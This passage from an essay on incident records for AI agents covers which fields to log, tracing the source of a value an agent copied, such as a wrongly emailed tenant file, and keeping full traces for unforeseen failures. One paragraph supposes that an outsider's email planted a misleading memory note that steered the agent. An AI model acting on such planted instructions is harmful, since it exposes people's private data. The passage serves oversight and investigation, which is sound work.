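A record needs a field for the AI's role because different roles call for different evidence. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates events in which an agent acted, an AI system was the target, a person acted on an AI system's output, or somebody was only running a test. An agent acted in 380 of its 487 records. If a clerk instead copied a wrong address from a chatbot's answer, an investigator would need to know what the clerk saw and checked, which no tool call would show. The registry also gives each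 record a number that it never reassigns and combines reports of the same event, so later findings stay with the original record.

An organisation can add fields for its own work, such as the type of scan at a hospital or the size of a payment at a bank. A standard format for these optional fields would let investigators compare them, as with event data recorders.

### The wrong address again

When the housing office's agent emails Anna Berg's file to a stranger, the employee types nothing extra. The software records the address the agent chose, the source of that address and the address the email tool used. Those fields separate all five possible causes:

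| Cause | Source of the address the agent chose | Did the tool use the same address? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's typing error | Employee's request | Yes |
| Error in the database | Database entry for Anna Berg | Yes |
| Misleading memory note | Memory note | Yes |
| Agent's confusion | Database entry for the other Berg | Yes |
| Fault in the email tool | Database entry for Anna Berg | No |

The agent's confusion now leaves its own sign, so an investigator no longer has to establish it by ruling out every other explanation. The core record can also use a consistent label instead of the address, as long as the office can still look up the original.

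This works only if the software finds the source by searching the agent's inputs for the address, because the agent's own account of its source could be wrong. If the address appears in two inputs, the software should list both. If it appears in none, the entry should read "no source found" so that nobody mistakes it for a missing value. The source must also lead to the database entry as it was at the time, because the office will probably correct the entry once the tenant complains.

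Suppose the source was a memory note and the tenant complains after 45 days, when the office has already deleted the traces. Writing the note was also an action, so it has its own core record. The source field in that record shows whether the note came from an employee's request or an outsider's email, so the office can still tell if an outsider may have planted it. But if the office didn't keep the email, it can't check how the message led the agent to save the note.

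The method suits values that an agent copies, such as addresses and account numbers, but is much less useful for judgements. If the agent wrongly classed a broken boiler as a minor repair, no input would contain the word "minor", so an investigator would need the full trace.

### Incidents that nobody foresaw

The main objection to a core record is that its designers can include only the fields they think to ask for. The recorders on the two Boeing 737s lacked the rudder measurements because earlier accidents had rarely required them. Car recorders now have a similar problem. The NTSB told NHTSA that investigators need more data about crashes involving driver assistance, but NHTSA extended the recording time without adding any fields.

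Agents make it even harder to predict what an investigator will need. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools, other agents and outside data while they run, so the conditions that cause an incident may never have existed during testing. Programmers also have trouble predicting what ordinary software should log. Zhao and colleagues found 28,821 changes to three large systems whose only purpose was to alter the logging, and 21,642 of them added log entries. They infer that developers often add entries only after a failure has shown the need.

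The yield calculation doesn't help here, because nobody can estimate s for a cause nobody has imagined. An incident that happens once in 100,000 runs also barely affects the average, even if it does more damage than all the others combined.

Full traces give better protection than a longer list of fields because they contain the text the agent read and wrote, so an investigator can later look for something nobody had thought to make a field. An operator could keep traces longer whenever an agent uses a tool or permission for the first time, or combines tools in a new way. This rule would still miss a new kind of harm from a familiar action, and the traces would not cover events outside the system.

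If an agent can do severe or irreversible harm, such as by moving large sums of money, the operator should keep the full trace of every run for a long time and strictly limit who can read it. The core record would then mainly help investigators find the right trace. For an agent that books meeting rooms, the loss of privacy from keeping every full trace is harder to justify, and the operator could accept that it may never explain a rare failure.

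The list of fields also has to change with experience. After each investigation, the investigator could note which possible causes they could not tell apart from the record, and which field would have let them do so. Removing fields is riskier than adding them, because a field that has not helped in five years may be useless, or it may be needed to explain a future incident, as rudder position once was.
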